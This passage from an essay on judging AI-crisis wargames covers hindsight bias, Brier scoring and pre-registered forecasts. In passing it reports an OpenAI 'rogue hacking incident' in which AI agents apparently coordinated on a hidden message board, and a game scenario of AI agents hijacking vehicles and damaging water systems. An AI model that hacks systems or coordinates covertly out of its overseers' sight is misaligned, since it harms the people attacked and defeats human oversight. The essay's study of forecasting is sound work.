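None of the Brennan games included a supplier's refusal as a check on the government, but one occurred in 2026. Reuters reports that Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that its relationship with the government broke down. Such a refusal works only while the government cannot get an equally good system elsewhere. Rosa Brooks worried about a quieter route, through dismissals that most people never notice. The one-third staff cut at the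 federal cybersecurity agency is a possible parallel, but the Daily Herald attributes it both to Trump's anger at the agency's past warnings about foreign propaganda and to a general drive to reduce the government payroll, so it is too ambiguous to count as a match.

### How hindsight flatters a game

Readers may compare Robot Insurgency with the Hugging Face attack because it resembles the attack more than RAND's other eight scenarios do. If each of the nine scenarios had an independent 10% chance of loosely resembling some real event within two years, the probability of at least one match would be 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. Someone who looks only at the scenario that matched will therefore greatly overestimate the significance of the match.

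Counting hits and misses after the event is also arbitrary, and a sympathetic judge and a hostile one could honestly reach opposite totals from the same facts. Robot Insurgency's deaths, damaged water systems and hijacked vehicles could count as one miss or three. The Guard deployment could count as a hit because it happened, or as a miss because the president in the game called up the Guard in all 50 states.

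A game should also get credit only for predicting what people did not already expect. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) notes that AI safety researchers and policy analysts had warned of such incidents for years. But some details surprised even one of the investigators, who studies AI risk professionally and lists them on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A forecast that agents would organise themselves on a hidden message board would have deserved much more credit than another warning about rogue AI.

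A game can influence the events later used to test its findings. Four of the 43 Intelligence Rising games were for AI companies. If a player from one of those companies later argued at work for a pause and the company agreed, the pause would count against the game's findings even if the game had helped cause it. There is no evidence that this happened, but organisers who want to influence decision-makers can't treat later decisions as a wholly independent test.

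### What organisers could record in advance

Before the first run, organisers could write ten or twenty dated statements that an outsider could later mark true or false, and name the source to be used for checking each one. One statement might be "By the end of 2027, at least one company that signed the White House accord will have published an outside auditor's findings." Players would give a probability for each statement before the game and again after it.

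The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose players put the chance that a company will publish an audit at 30% before the game and 50% after it. Their score improves from 0.49 to 0.25 if a company publishes one and worsens from 0.09 to 0.25 if none does. One forecast is too little to judge by, but an average over many would show whether playing had made people better forecasters.

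Players' forecasts might also improve simply because they had spent two hours thinking about the subject. To test this, organisers could randomly assign some participants to read the same briefing and discuss it without playing. If both groups forecast equally well, the game's value must come from something else, such as practising decisions or meeting colleagues.

Many useful statements would be conditional, because organisers care about crises that may never happen. An example is "If AI agents attack an American company, their developer will identify them before any government agency does." Organisers would score this only if such an attack occurred. They should also ask players, before play and in the debrief, which person or institution missing from the game could most change the outcome. Players in the Brennan games might have named a grand jury, and players in Robot Insurgency might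 have named the engineer who decides whether to stop a test.

An independent body could hold the sealed forecasts until the deadline and then publish all of them, including the wrong ones. Organisers of confidential exercises could also take part, because publishing the forecasts need not reveal who played or how anyone tried to seize power in the game.
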